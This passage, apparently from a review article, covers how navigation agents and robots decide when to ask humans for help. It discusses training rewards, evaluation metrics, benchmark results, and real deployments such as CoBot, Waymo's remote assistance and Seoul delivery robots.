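Each word equals 1 if the event happens at that step and 0 if it doesn't. A subgoal is a necessary part of the task, such as picking up the right cup. *K* is the smallest number of questions that would identify the target, so the agent can earn at most one point per episode from useful questions. The agent loses 0.05 for each question beyond its budget, which is normally *K*, and 0.01 for every step.

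It's difficult to write a program that recognises a useful question. If all four cups are on the same table, for example, "Is it the red cup?" is more useful than "Is it on the table?", which rules out none of them. Ramrakhya and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3, a language model from Meta, a complete list of the objects and their places, and it wrote out the subgoals and every sequence of questions that would identify the target. There were only three forms of question, so they could prepare all the rewards and answers in advance and didn't have to run the language model during the 50 million steps of training.

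Ramrakhya and colleagues also had to correct a bias against asking. As in KnowNo, long sentences tend to score low, because the probabilities of their words are multiplied together. Suppose the model gives each of the ten words in a question a probability of 0.8, and each of the three words in "pick red bowl" a probability of 0.6. The question scores 0.11 and the command 0.22, so the agent would usually pick up the bowl, even though each word in the question had a higher probability. They averaged the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which removes the disadvantage of length.

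The next table shows the results of using simpler rewards. "New scenes" have unfamiliar arrangements of furniture and objects. "New tasks" are also in new scenes, and require more questions than the training tasks.

| Training | Success, new scenes | Success, new tasks | Questions asked ÷ questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 0% | 0% | 0 and 0 |
| Reward for success and subgoals | 34.9% | 16.5% | 3.8 and 2.9 |
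| Full reward, but no ask action | 33.7% | 22.4% | 0 and 0 |
| Full reward | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 and 2.5 |

An agent rewarded only for success learned nothing, probably because it never managed by chance to find the cups, choose the right one, and deliver it to the right table. An agent rewarded for subgoals asked nearly four times as many questions as it needed in new scenes but did no better than one that couldn't ask, so an agent can ask many questions without having learned anything about how to ask. A program that picked a cup at random and delivered it perfectly succeeded in 37.3% of episodes in those scenes.

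Ramrakhya and colleagues compared their agent with prompted GPT-4o and with the same small model trained to imitate about 40,000 successful journeys. Those journeys came from a program that explored the whole scene before it asked anything.

| | Success, new scenes | Success, new tasks | Questions asked ÷ questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% | 1.9 and 1.1 |
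| GPT-4o with examples and a text list of what it has seen | 61.8% | 49.2% | 3.2 and 2.2 |
| Small model, imitation | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 and 0.8 |
| Small model, reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 and 2.5 |
| GPT-4o with examples and a text list of everything | 96.2% | 94.7% | 2.3 and 1.9 |

The imitating model's ratio fell by almost half on the new tasks, which suggests that it asked roughly as many questions as before, although it needed to ask more. It had learned to choose between two objects, for example, but the new tasks had three or four. The reinforcement learning agent's ratio hardly changed, so it asked more when the task required it. This is the clearest evidence in the comparison that it had learned something about when to ask.

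GPT-4o's results depended mostly on the information it had about the scene. With a complete list of objects and a few examples, it beat every trained model, so it could reason about questions well enough. It did badly when it had to explore and interpret pictures. GPT-4o is far weaker than current models, so its low scores are a poor guide to how well prompting works today.

The trained agent still asked about two and a half times as many questions as necessary, perhaps because the penalty for asking was small. A success earned 10 points and each extra question subtracted 0.06, including the penalty for the step, so asking raised the expected score if it increased the chance of success by more than 0.6 percentage points. Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained separate agents with budgets of up to four extra questions. Success and the number of questions both rose with the budget. An owner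 who wanted fewer interruptions would need an agent trained with a smaller budget.

Ask-to-Act leaves out much of what makes navigation hard, since the agent can go to a named table or pick up a cup with a single command that the simulator carries out. Open-ended questions would be harder to reward, because nobody could list all the good ones in advance. Ramrakhya and colleagues expect a language model's rewards to be less accurate for such questions, and don't know how accurate the rewards need to be.

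### When nobody answers

An agent that always has help in training may come to depend on it. In *Good Time to Ask*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained agents to find objects such as an apple in simulated kitchens. An agent could ask whether the object was in view, and if it was, the helper marked its position in the picture. Each question lost the agent 0.01 points, the same as any other step, while success earned 10. The table shows success rates with familiar objects in familiar kitchens.

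| Helper available in training | Success with a helper | Success without a helper |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 35.2% |
| In every episode | 70.9% | 4.8% |
| In 75% of episodes | 72.1% | 33.9% |
| In 25% of episodes | 51.6% | 40.6% |

The agent that always had a helper during training did much worse without one than an agent that had never asked a question. It had presumably relied on the helper to recognise the apple. Removing the helper from a quarter of the training episodes fixed this without hurting performance in familiar kitchens. Agents trained this way also received a signal indicating whether a helper was available, so they could learn a different way of searching for each case.

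Training the agent with a helper only part of the time lowered its success with a helper more in new kitchens than in familiar ones. In new kitchens with a helper available, the agent trained with a constant helper succeeded in 71.4% of episodes, and the one trained with a helper 75% of the time succeeded in 50.1%. Without a helper, though, the first agent succeeded in only 1.3%. An owner can't answer every message, so a builder should at least test the robot with nobody replying.

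### Prompting without training

EvoLife, the system of Sheng and colleagues, uses a general model without training it to ask questions. The model receives the task and software tools, including ones that move the robot, search its memory, and send a question to a person. It decides when to use each tool and can ask up to ten questions per task. EvoLife achieved its near-perfect scores on VL-LN Bench and CoIN with GPT-6 Astra. These scores were far above those of any trained navigator, but EvoLife had a guide that could see the shortest path.

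A prompted model can adjust how often it asks to how much help it needs, without any change to the training data or a penalty. The scripted examples don't teach this. In the route-following test, the weaker DeepSeek V4.1-Flash asked about twice as many questions as GPT-6 Astra, and both nearly always succeeded.

Smaller models are less dependable. In Zorzi and colleagues' picture-comparison test, the small model asked far too many questions before its training, while a newer model with 30 billion parameters asked only 0.12 per picture. When the description was only a category, the larger model was right 2% of the time. A builder can't predict from the prompt whether a model will ask too many questions or too few, and has to count them in a trial.

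The software around the model also affects performance. Sheng and colleagues compared EvoLife with NavHarness, which also uses GPT-6 Astra, on a test in which the robot must reach several goals in a row. EvoLife completed 94.0% of the sequences and NavHarness completed 36.9%. The two systems differ in how they move and remember, so asking may account for only part of the gap.

Prompting a large model is slow. On first visits in the route-following test, GPT-6 Astra took 164 seconds and about 16 decisions per episode, or roughly ten seconds per decision. That is fast enough for a robot that fetches one chair, but too slow for one that has to react to people in a corridor. A robot in a building with a poor connection may also need a model small enough to run on board.

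Training is still worthwhile in these cases, and the examples should come from situations that the small model itself finds difficult. Chi and colleagues tried something close to this. They let their learned navigator ask questions on 1,500 routes in new houses, then trained it further on the journeys that the answers had corrected. Without asking questions, it then succeeded in 55.4% of episodes on 849 other instructions in the same houses, compared with 50.4% after the same amount of extra training on routes with computer-written instructions. The navigator had chosen to ask the questions behind the corrected journeys, unlike the scripted questions in VL-LN Bench.

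## Testing whether asking helped

Suppose the robot finds the right chair in 40 of 100 trials and asks its owner three questions in each. These figures don't show whether the questions helped. The robot might have found the chair without them, or it might have succeeded mainly because its owner knew the route. To find out, a tester has to repeat the trials with the same houses, starting points and targets, and change only the asking.

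### Four comparison runs

| Run to compare with the normal one | What the difference measures | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions off | The total effect of asking | An agent that depends on help does unusually badly alone |
| A limit of one question, then two, and so on | What each extra question adds | The agent may not use its whole allowance |
| The same number of questions at random moments | The effect of good timing | Random questions may also differ in content |
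| All the information at the start, no questions | Whether the agent needed a conversation or only the facts | "All the information" often leaves out directions |

A tester can cut off help by removing the ask action or by keeping the helper silent. With a silent helper, the agent still wastes steps on asking. Huang and colleagues used both methods: they set a limit of zero questions when their navigator knew only the target's category, and used a silent helper when it had a full description.

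Running the same episodes with and without questions makes even a small test informative, because the tester can count how many outcomes changed. In the route-following test by Sheng and colleagues, 14 of 100 episodes failed without questions and succeeded with them, and none changed the other way. Chance would almost never produce 14 changes in the same direction.

To test whether questions only make up for a weakness elsewhere in the agent, researchers can also turn off another part of it. Zhao and colleagues did this with their navigator's spatial memory, a written record of the places it has visited. Dialogue raised the success rate from 14.0% to 28.0% without the memory and from 20.0% to 35.3% with it. The gain was about the same in both cases, so the questions weren't simply replacing a missing memory.

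A large gain from help can also mean that an agent performs badly alone. In the simulated kitchens of Zhang, Yu and colleagues, the agent trained with constant help gained 66 percentage points from having a helper, while the one trained with help in 75% of episodes gained only 38. The first gained more because it was nearly helpless alone, and the second did better both with and without a helper. A tester should therefore also compare the agent with a good navigator that never learned to ask.

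Comparing an agent that chooses when to ask with one that asks at random moments shows how much timing matters. VNLA, the early system with an advisor, is one of the few systems with all the runs needed to measure this. In new houses, its navigator gained 28 points with help. About two thirds of that gain came from getting help at random moments, and the other third came from better timing.

Comparing two ways of timing questions works only if the agent asks the same number in both runs. Shen and colleagues compared asking when confused with asking at fixed intervals, but their agent asked more than twice as often when it asked every three steps. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues report a run with random timing, so their results show that answers helped but not that the navigators asked at the right moments.

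The last comparison, with all the information given at the start, has produced conflicting results. Huang and colleagues' navigator did slightly better with a full description and a silent helper (21.8%) than with only a category and dialogue (20.2%). Zhao and colleagues found that dialogue worked much better than a full description. They conclude that complete information can't replace well-chosen questions, but their oracle gave directions on request and their description contained none. A fairer comparison would also provide a written route at the start.

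### What a question count leaves out

Researchers calculate the question count (NQ) in different ways. Suppose an agent succeeds in two of ten episodes after asking one question in each, and fails in the other eight after asking ten in each. It asked 82 questions, an average of 8.2 per episode, but the average is 1 if only successful episodes are counted, as Taioli and colleagues do.

The choice of which episodes to count affects published comparisons. Sheng and colleagues list 1.13 questions for AIUTA on CoIN and 2.83 for their own system, EvoLife. AIUTA's figure covers only the 6.7% of episodes in which it succeeded, so the user might have answered many more questions in the rest. EvoLife succeeded in all 100 of its episodes, so its figure covers them all. In their question-asking test, Zorzi and colleagues instead count questions per picture, which gives lower numbers than counting per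 episode.

An agent that never asks questions gets a perfect score on question count, so a low count isn't necessarily good. Counting questions also gives a request for directions the same weight as a yes-or-no question. Weighted Success Rate addresses this by giving each type of question its own penalty.

The number of questions an agent asks also doesn't measure how well it uses the answers. Zhao and colleagues ran their navigator with seven models, which all asked between 3.2 and 3.8 questions per episode. Success rates ranged from 17.8% with the weakest model to 41.6% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They didn't report a run without questions for each model, so the stronger models may have used the answers better or may have been better navigators anyway.

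### Mean Success Progress

Huang and colleagues proposed Mean Success Progress (MSP) to combine the benefit of dialogue and the number of questions in one figure. The tester runs the agent with no questions, then with a limit of one, two and so on up to *n*, and averages the gains:

MSP = (1/*n*) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s*₀)

Here *s*₀ is the success rate without questions and *s*ᵢ is the rate with a limit of *i*. Their own navigator had these results over 500 episodes:

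| Limit | Questions asked | Success | Gain over no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4% | – |
| 1 | 1.00 | 15.8% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 18.6% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 18.0% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.74 | 18.2% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.76 | 20.2% | 4.8 |

The gains add up to 13.8, so MSP is 13.8 / 5 = 2.76 percentage points. An agent that gets its whole benefit from one question scores higher than an agent that needs five questions for the same benefit, because the early gain counts again at every higher limit.

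MSP also depends on factors unrelated to the quality of the questions, such as the highest limit the tester chooses. If the tests had gone up to ten and success had stayed at 20.2%, the same navigator would have scored 3.78. The baseline matters too, because an agent that almost always fails alone has more to gain from asking. MSP would therefore rank the worse of the two kitchen agents first.

Chance probably also explains much of the rise in success between the limits of four and five. The navigator asked about ten more questions in total and succeeded in ten more episodes. For the questions alone to explain this, nearly every extra one would have had to turn a failure into a success. Without the rise, MSP would be 2.36.

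Cao and colleagues use the same abbreviation for a different measure, mean success per question. They divide the gain by the average number of questions asked:

MSP = (*s* − *s*₀) / NQ

By this formula, Huang and colleagues' navigator scores (20.2 − 15.4) / 1.76 = 2.73. This gain per question is close to the navigator's original score of 2.76 only by coincidence, since the original score is an average gain over five limits.

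Dividing by the number of questions favours an agent that stops after its most useful one. SAIN, Cao and colleagues' navigator, scores 9.00 when it may ask only for a description and 3.02 when it may ask freely, although its success rate is higher when it may ask freely (25.4% against 20.6%). An agent that asked one question in 100 episodes and succeeded in one extra episode as a result would score 100.

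The freer version of SAIN asked 3.58 more questions per episode than the other version and gained 4.8 points, or about 1.3 points for each extra question. For a builder choosing between the two, whether that gain is worthwhile depends on how much the owner minds being interrupted. Readers can calculate the gain per question from a table of success and questions at each limit, but not from a single score.

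### QAsk-Nav: questions without the walking

All these comparisons require full navigation episodes, which can take up to five minutes each in a simulator. A failure may also have nothing to do with the questions. Zorzi and colleagues therefore built QAsk-Nav (Question-Asking Navigation), a benchmark that scores questions separately from movement. Its question-asking part works like this:

1. The model being tested receives a description of the target. The oracle receives a picture of it.
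2. The model sees a picture of an object in the same category. It can say that this is the target, say that it isn't, or ask the oracle a question.
3. After a correct decision, the model sees the next picture. A wrong decision ends the episode.
4. The target appears last, after a varying number of distractors.

Pictures from navigation episodes rarely show objects that look nearly alike, so Zorzi and colleagues made distractors by using an image editor, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, to change one to five details of each original picture, such as the colour of a sofa or the plant beside it. The edited pictures are harder to tell apart than most real objects. But they are clearer than what a robot often sees, so the test leaves out bad camera angles.

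About 400 of the 1,400 episodes are for testing. Three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-30B) took turns as the oracle, and the table gives the average scores. Averaging makes the scores depend less on any one oracle, although Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-30B sometimes answered their own questions.

| Model | Correct decisions | Episodes without a mistake | Questions per picture | Time per episode |
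|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.5% | 0.3% | 2.74 | 1.7 s |
| AIUTA | 30.3% | 19.9% | 1.15 | 177.8 s |
| Light-CoNav | 45.1% | 33.2% | 0.20 | 1.2 s |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 32.1% | 27.6% | 0.12 | 1.6 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.3% | 89.4% | 0.96 | 13.2 s |

Light-CoNav is Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on Zorzi and colleagues' examples. Gemini 3 Flash asked roughly one question per picture and made far fewer mistakes than the other models. Qwen3-VL-30B asked the fewest questions and got only about a third of its decisions right.

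The second column, the share of episodes without a mistake, is safer to compare. Episodes have about 4.8 pictures on average, so a program that always answered "not the target" would get roughly 79% of its decisions right and beat every model except Gemini 3 Flash, but it would fail every episode at the last picture. Zorzi and colleagues report the share of episodes without a mistake for this reason.

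They also varied how much information they gave the model at the start. The table shows the six levels of description, with one cabinet as an example, and the share of correct decisions at each.

| Description | AIUTA | Light-CoNav | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bathroom cabinet" | 42% | 6% | 2% |
| "Dark blue cabinet" | 34% | 45% | 24% |
| "Dark blue cabinet with silver handles" | 30% | 58% | 40% |
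| "Cabinet underneath a white sink" | 32% | 43% | 34% |
| "Dark blue cabinet underneath a white sink" | 24% | 61% | 47% |
| "Dark blue cabinet with silver handles underneath a white sink" | 20% | 68% | 54% |

When given only a category, Light-CoNav and Qwen3-VL-30B usually decided at once instead of asking, and nearly always failed. AIUTA did best at this level and worst with the fullest description. Extra details may have hurt it because each one is another chance for its small vision model to see a mismatch that isn't there. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93% over all six levels, so it can't have failed badly at any of them.

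The test separates the effect of asking from the agent's movement, but not from its ability to recognise the target. Light-CoNav got 68% of its decisions right with the fullest descriptions, when it could often recognise the target without help. A run with an oracle that gives no answers would show how much the questions helped, but Zorzi and colleagues don't report one.

A model may also behave differently once it has a task to finish. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when AI agents should ask before acting, gave models the same 48 scenarios in two forms. The model either judged a proposed action, with the option of asking the user, or had to do the task with software tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgements but only 4.2% of the tasks, and the rates for Gemini 3.6 Flash were 40.0% and 6.7%. The two forms also differed in wording and response format, so the cause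 of the drop is unclear. QAsk-Nav is closer to real action than those judgements because the model makes the decision itself, but the model still has no journey to complete.

### From good questions to finding the object

Zorzi and colleagues also tested full navigation on the CoIN episodes, with new descriptions at the most detailed level. Light-CoNav and AIUTA both used VLFM to explore.

| | Known categories | Synonyms | New categories |
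|---|---|---|---|
| AIUTA, success | 10.5% | 14.9% | 7.8% |
| Light-CoNav, success | 12.2% | 14.2% | 9.6% |
| AIUTA, questions | 1.31 | 1.48 | 1.37 |
| Light-CoNav, questions | 1.29 | 1.65 | 1.35 |

In the picture test, Light-CoNav made more than three times as many correct decisions as AIUTA with such descriptions. In navigation, it led by less than two points on two parts of the collection and trailed on the third. Its lead on new categories was about eight episodes out of 459, which could easily be chance. Better decisions about pictures made little difference to navigation, probably because the robot often failed to reach the target or get a good view of it.

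Zorzi and colleagues attribute part of the improvement over earlier results to their clearer descriptions. For AIUTA, however, the earlier results are Taioli and colleagues' published figures, from an agent that started with only a category. The comparison is therefore closer to a test of giving the agent all the information at the start, and it shows gains of only 0.5 to 3.0 points. The oracle also changed, so the descriptions may not account for all of those gains.

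Newer models have pushed these scores much higher, but skill with pictures still doesn't guarantee success. Gemini 3 Flash got 93% of its decisions right in QAsk-Nav, but it succeeded in 41.1% of episodes when Zhao and colleagues used it as their navigator. It came within 1.5 m of the target at some point in 59.4% of episodes.

EvoLife, with GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 100 of its CoIN episodes, which used new categories. Allowing for chance, its success rate on such episodes is probably at least 97%. The low scores of AIUTA and Light-CoNav are therefore due to the limits of those navigators rather than of the task. EvoLife's guide gave it directions, whereas CoIN's usual oracle has only a picture of the target. Running EvoLife with that oracle, and again with none, would show how much of its success came from the directions.

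### Can a program stand in for a person?

Almost all these results come from tests with simulated helpers. Researchers have checked a few of the results by having people answer questions from the same navigators. The table includes a rough 95% margin of error for the difference between the two success rates.

| Who navigated | Episodes | Success, person helping | Success, program helping | Margin | Questions, person helping | Questions, program helping |
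|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUTA, on CoIN | 40 | 42.5% | 42.5% | ±22 points | 1.29 | 1.10 |
| Trained navigator, on VL-LN Bench | 100 | 16% | 17% | ±10 points | 1.54 | 1.66 |
| A person, on VL-LN Bench | 100 | 93% | 91% | ±8 points | 2.04 | 9.72 |

For the CoIN test, Taioli and colleagues recruited 20 people, who took two episodes each. They found identical success rates and concluded that the simulated helper is reliable. The margin of error for one success rate *p* over *N* episodes is about

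1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

With *p* = 0.425 and *N* = 40, the margin of error is 15 percentage points. The margin for the difference between two such rates is √2 times as large, or about 22 points. A test of this size might therefore show no difference even if people were much better or much worse helpers than the program. The true margin may be smaller because both helpers had the same episodes, but Taioli and colleagues don't report how many outcomes changed between helpers. Narrowing the 22-point margin to five points would take about 750 episodes with each kind of helper.

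The researchers also chose episodes where the target was easy to detect, which is why success was much higher than AIUTA's usual rate. The participants had a picture of the target in front of them, so the test doesn't cover people who answer from memory.

The trained navigator on VL-LN Bench wasn't a sensitive test of helper quality either. Dialogue had raised its success by less than five points in the main experiment, so even a much worse helper could have lowered that success only slightly.

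When people navigated, success was again similar with both helpers, but people needed almost five times as many exchanges with the program. Huang and colleagues explain that the program couldn't answer some questions, and that people tend to ask an AI system for extra confirmation. A simulated helper can therefore give a realistic success rate but a very unrealistic question count. The trained navigator didn't have this problem, perhaps because its questions resembled the ones the program was built to answer.

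Zorzi and colleagues also checked QAsk-Nav with human helpers, who took 4 to 15 seconds to reply, compared with about 2 seconds for a model. With the most detailed descriptions, the model being tested scored 96% with simulated helpers and 94% with people. The researchers report similar agreement at the other levels of detail, but they don't say how many episodes involved people, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. They are also inconsistent about whether Gemini 3 Flash or Light-CoNav asked the questions in the human trial. Agreement at the most detailed level is weak evidence because a model that already has a full description rarely depends on the answers.

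A tester who can't recruit enough people can at least make the simulated helper less reliable. *DialFRED* (2022), a test of household tasks in simulated rooms, includes a helper that answers only half of the questions of one type. When this helper withheld half of the answers about where objects were, the trained agent asked 28% fewer location questions and 81% more questions about directions. Unreliable helpers also reduced success less for trained agents than for agents that asked at random.

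## Working with real helpers

A simulated helper answers at once, however many questions it gets, but a person may be busy, out of the room, slow to reply or wrong. Office robots and driverless vehicles have had to work with real people, and their records show problems that tests in simulated houses leave out.

### A robot that asks where it is

*An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes CoBot, a wheeled robot at Carnegie Mellon University that led visitors to meetings around an office building. CoBot had no arms and sometimes lost track of its position. When it was lost, the visitor could click its location on a map.

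CoBot used wifi signals to estimate its position and kept a set of possible positions. It could ask for help when these were too spread out (a standard deviation above 2 m), when they required different next moves, or based on some combination of the two. The table compares these rules on a route of about 818 m with twelve meetings.

| When CoBot asks | Questions | Questions in corridors | Driving time | Time waiting for answers |
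|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 1,666 s | 0 s |
| The guesses are spread out | 25 | 16 | 1,523 s | 200 s |
| The guesses call for different moves | 38 | 10 | 1,495 s | 304 s |
| Either | 62 | 19 | 1,511 s | 496 s |
| Both | 8 | 0 | 1,547 s | 64 s |

The last rule kept CoBot from asking questions whose answers wouldn't have changed what it did. Halfway down a corridor, CoBot might not know its position to within several metres, but it would keep going whichever of its guesses was right.

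Including stops to recalculate its position, CoBot took 1,653 seconds with the last rule and 1,692 seconds without asking, a difference of only 39 seconds. The waiting time was exactly eight seconds per question under every rule, so it looks like a fixed allowance rather than a measured delay. If each of the eight answers had taken 13 seconds, asking would have saved no time.

Rosenthal and colleagues expected people to click slightly in the wrong place, so CoBot scattered its new guesses around the click. They don't report how accurate the clicks were.

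Five people who had never been in the building then tried the robot on a shorter schedule. Four of them thought it asked too many questions, but four would use it again. The one who wouldn't said that fewer questions would change his mind.

### Finding someone at the lift

Visitors stayed with CoBot, so it never had to look for a helper. When it began to run errands between floors alone, it had to find someone to press the lift buttons and hold the doors. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, asked 50 people whom the robot should approach. For help with the lift, 60% of the answers favoured checking for someone already at the lift before disturbing a person in a nearby office. Most people were willing to walk up to 15 m to help, but they were less willing if the robot had asked them recently or often, or if they reached the lift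 and found that somebody else could have helped.

CoBot therefore waited at the lift first. If nobody helped, it chose the office with the lowest expected cost. Leaving out two smaller terms, for a wasted trip and for a helper who can't do the job, the cost is

cost = *T* + α(*A* + *w* · *W*) + (1 − α*w*) · *F*

Here *T* is the robot's trip to the office, α is the chance that someone is there, *A* is the penalty for interrupting them, *w* is the chance that they agree, *W* is their walk to the lift, and *F* is the penalty for having to try elsewhere.

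Suppose CoBot must choose between two occupied offices, with invented costs in seconds. *A* is 30 and *F* is 300 for both. The nearer office has *T* = 20, *W* = 20 and *w* = 0.4, which is low because its occupant helped yesterday, so its cost is 238. The farther office has *T* = 60, *W* = 40 and *w* = 0.8, so its cost is 182 and CoBot should go there.

The robot also needed a rule for when to stop waiting at the lift. When Rosenthal and Veloso modelled arrivals there as random, the robot never left, so they set a time limit that kept the total time to at most twice the expected time for finding someone in an office. In simulation, compared with a robot that went straight to the offices, this halved the number of offices visited on a floor where someone used the lift every five minutes, and cut it by 20% where someone came every ten. The robot that went straight to the offices found help sooner.

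In the real building, helpers' behaviour changed a lot over time. In the first phase, CoBot waited at the lift for help and completed 66 trips between floors, with an average wait of one minute. People were curious about the robot, and some followed it around. By the second phase the novelty had worn off, and CoBot waited an average of 190 seconds before it gave up and went to look for someone. Rosenthal and Veloso note that this is shorter than the five to ten minutes expected if the robot only waited at the lift, but the 190 seconds don't include the search that followed. They also don't report how many office workers refused. A trial lasting a few days would have given a very optimistic picture of how quickly people help.

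Willingness to help also varies between people, and in the same person from one moment to the next. *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues) separates these two causes, so that a robot needn't judge a helpful person unhelpful because they were busy.

### Cars that consult remote staff

A company can pay people to answer its agent's questions, so the agent doesn't have to find a willing stranger. Waymo (2024), which runs driverless taxis, compares its remote staff to a friend on the phone. The car asks them for information in unusual situations, but it stays in control and keeps using its own sensors before and after the reply.

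According to Waymo's February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, each request goes to an available agent certified for that type of request, and staff don't watch particular cars. Requests range from checking whether the car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The agent answers within seconds and then returns to a shared pool. The car can reject the advice, and it settles the vast majority of its questions by itself before an agent replies.

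The simulated navigators in earlier sections use a step to ask and then wait. Waymo's cars ask early and keep working on the problem while they wait, which makes up for much of the delay. But many of their questions prove unnecessary, and some of these may still take up a human helper's time.

A mistaken helper can still mislead a car that is free to reject advice. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigator, describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, then asked remote staff whether this was a school bus with active signals. One of them answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

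*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, treats the case as evidence against the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. It also raises the possibility that a slow connection gave the agent old information. Investigators haven't yet established the cause. But the agent worked in Michigan, and Waymo's median one-way delay from its US centres is about 150 milliseconds, so a typical delay wouldn't explain why the agent missed a bus that had stopped to load children.

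A car that asks whether a stopped bus is loading is unsure itself, so it has little basis for overruling the answer. It can still consider which mistake would be worse, since waiting behind a harmless bus wastes a minute but passing a loading one could kill a child. A safer design might therefore require a second agent to agree before the car moves.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended its service and told the cars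 to pull over.

The city's account is much harsher. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. That is half the fleet Waymo reported for six cities two months later, so the figure may count some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) adds that a city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company.

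Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Management and software are hard to separate here, because the software controlled when cars sent requests, while the company chose how many people would be available to answer them.

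Three days later, Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported the company's main response, a software update that gives cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo later told city officials that it had also trained more hotline staff, improved staffing for major incidents and begun ranking problems by priority. It wouldn't disclose its ratio of staff to vehicles or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, so outsiders can't tell whether the new arrangements would cope with another power cut.

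### Why simultaneous questions cause long waits

A short calculation shows how a system that works well every day can fail like this. Suppose one person helps 20 robots. Each robot asks an average of one question an hour, at random moments, and every answer takes exactly one minute. The helper is busy for a share ρ = 20/60, or one third, of the time. For random arrivals and a fixed answering time *s*, the average wait before the helper turns to a question is

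wait = ρ · *s* / (2(1 − ρ))

This gives a quarter of a minute, or 15 seconds.

Suppose all 20 robots ask at the same moment. The first gets the helper's attention immediately, the second after one minute and the last after 19. The average wait is 9.5 minutes, 38 times as long as before, although the helper answers the same 20 questions in the same hour. The table shows the same calculation for larger fleets.

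| Robots per helper | Helper's time in use | Average wait, independent questions | Average wait, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 15 seconds | 9.5 minutes |
| 40 | 67% | 1 minute | 19.5 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 4.5 minutes | 26.5 minutes |

Sharing helpers between fleets shortens waits when robots ask independently, but not when they all ask at once. With ten helpers for 200 robots, fewer than one in 100 independent questions would have to wait. If all 200 robots asked at once, each helper would have to answer 20 questions in turn, and the average wait would again be 9.5 minutes.

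Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026. If 1,500 cars had each sent them one question at the same time, and each answer had taken 30 seconds, the agents would have needed almost 11 minutes to answer them all. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every agent could drop all other work and that no car asked again at another dark signal. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. A system that handles each request separately can't easily find that order.

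The power cut may also have weakened the connection to the helpers. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Waymo, however, blames the backlog.

The simplest way to handle simultaneous questions is to answer them together. If 20 robots are all unsure about the same closed road, the helper can answer them all in one minute. Waymo's software update similarly gives the whole fleet information that many cars would otherwise have requested separately. But the update covers only power cuts, and another event, such as a flood or an earthquake, could confuse the cars in a way that nobody has prepared for.

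A fleet can also set its robots to ask less often when the queue is long. The usual value calculation gives each question a fixed penalty. But in a queue of 20, the first question also makes the 19 other robots wait an extra minute. A robot that received the queue length could add this delay to the penalty and handle the easier junctions alone.

### How many machines one person can serve

Woowa Brothers runs delivery robots in Seoul. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports figures that the company announced in December 2026, based solely on its own operating data. The service began in February 2025 with four robots and now has more than 20, which travel over 7,000 km a month.

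Despite the headline, the 99.2% is a share of distance, not journeys. A robot that needed a person for 16 m of every 2 km delivery would get the same score without ever completing a delivery alone. The remaining 0.8% comes to about 56 km a month. The announcement doesn't give the number or duration of interventions, which a company needs to plan its staffing.

It does report two changes since the launch. Interventions per delivery have fallen to about one eighth, and one operator can oversee more than 20 robots instead of two or three. These figures are consistent, because if each robot makes as many deliveries as before, eight times fewer interventions would let one person handle 16 to 24 robots with the same workload. The company also stopped making operators watch every robot continuously and now gives them a task only when a robot needs help. Without that change, operators probably couldn't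 have kept track of that many robots, even if they had time for the interventions.

Waymo's figures of 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles work out at about 43 vehicles per agent. This doesn't mean that its cars need half as much help as the Seoul robots, because the workload depends on how often the machines ask and how long each answer takes. None of the seven companies questioned by Senator Markey's office would disclose how often staff intervene. The ratio also doesn't show how many operators are needed in reserve. One operator could oversee roughly the whole Seoul fleet on a normal day, but heavy snow might leave every robot needing help at once.

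### What the machine does while it waits

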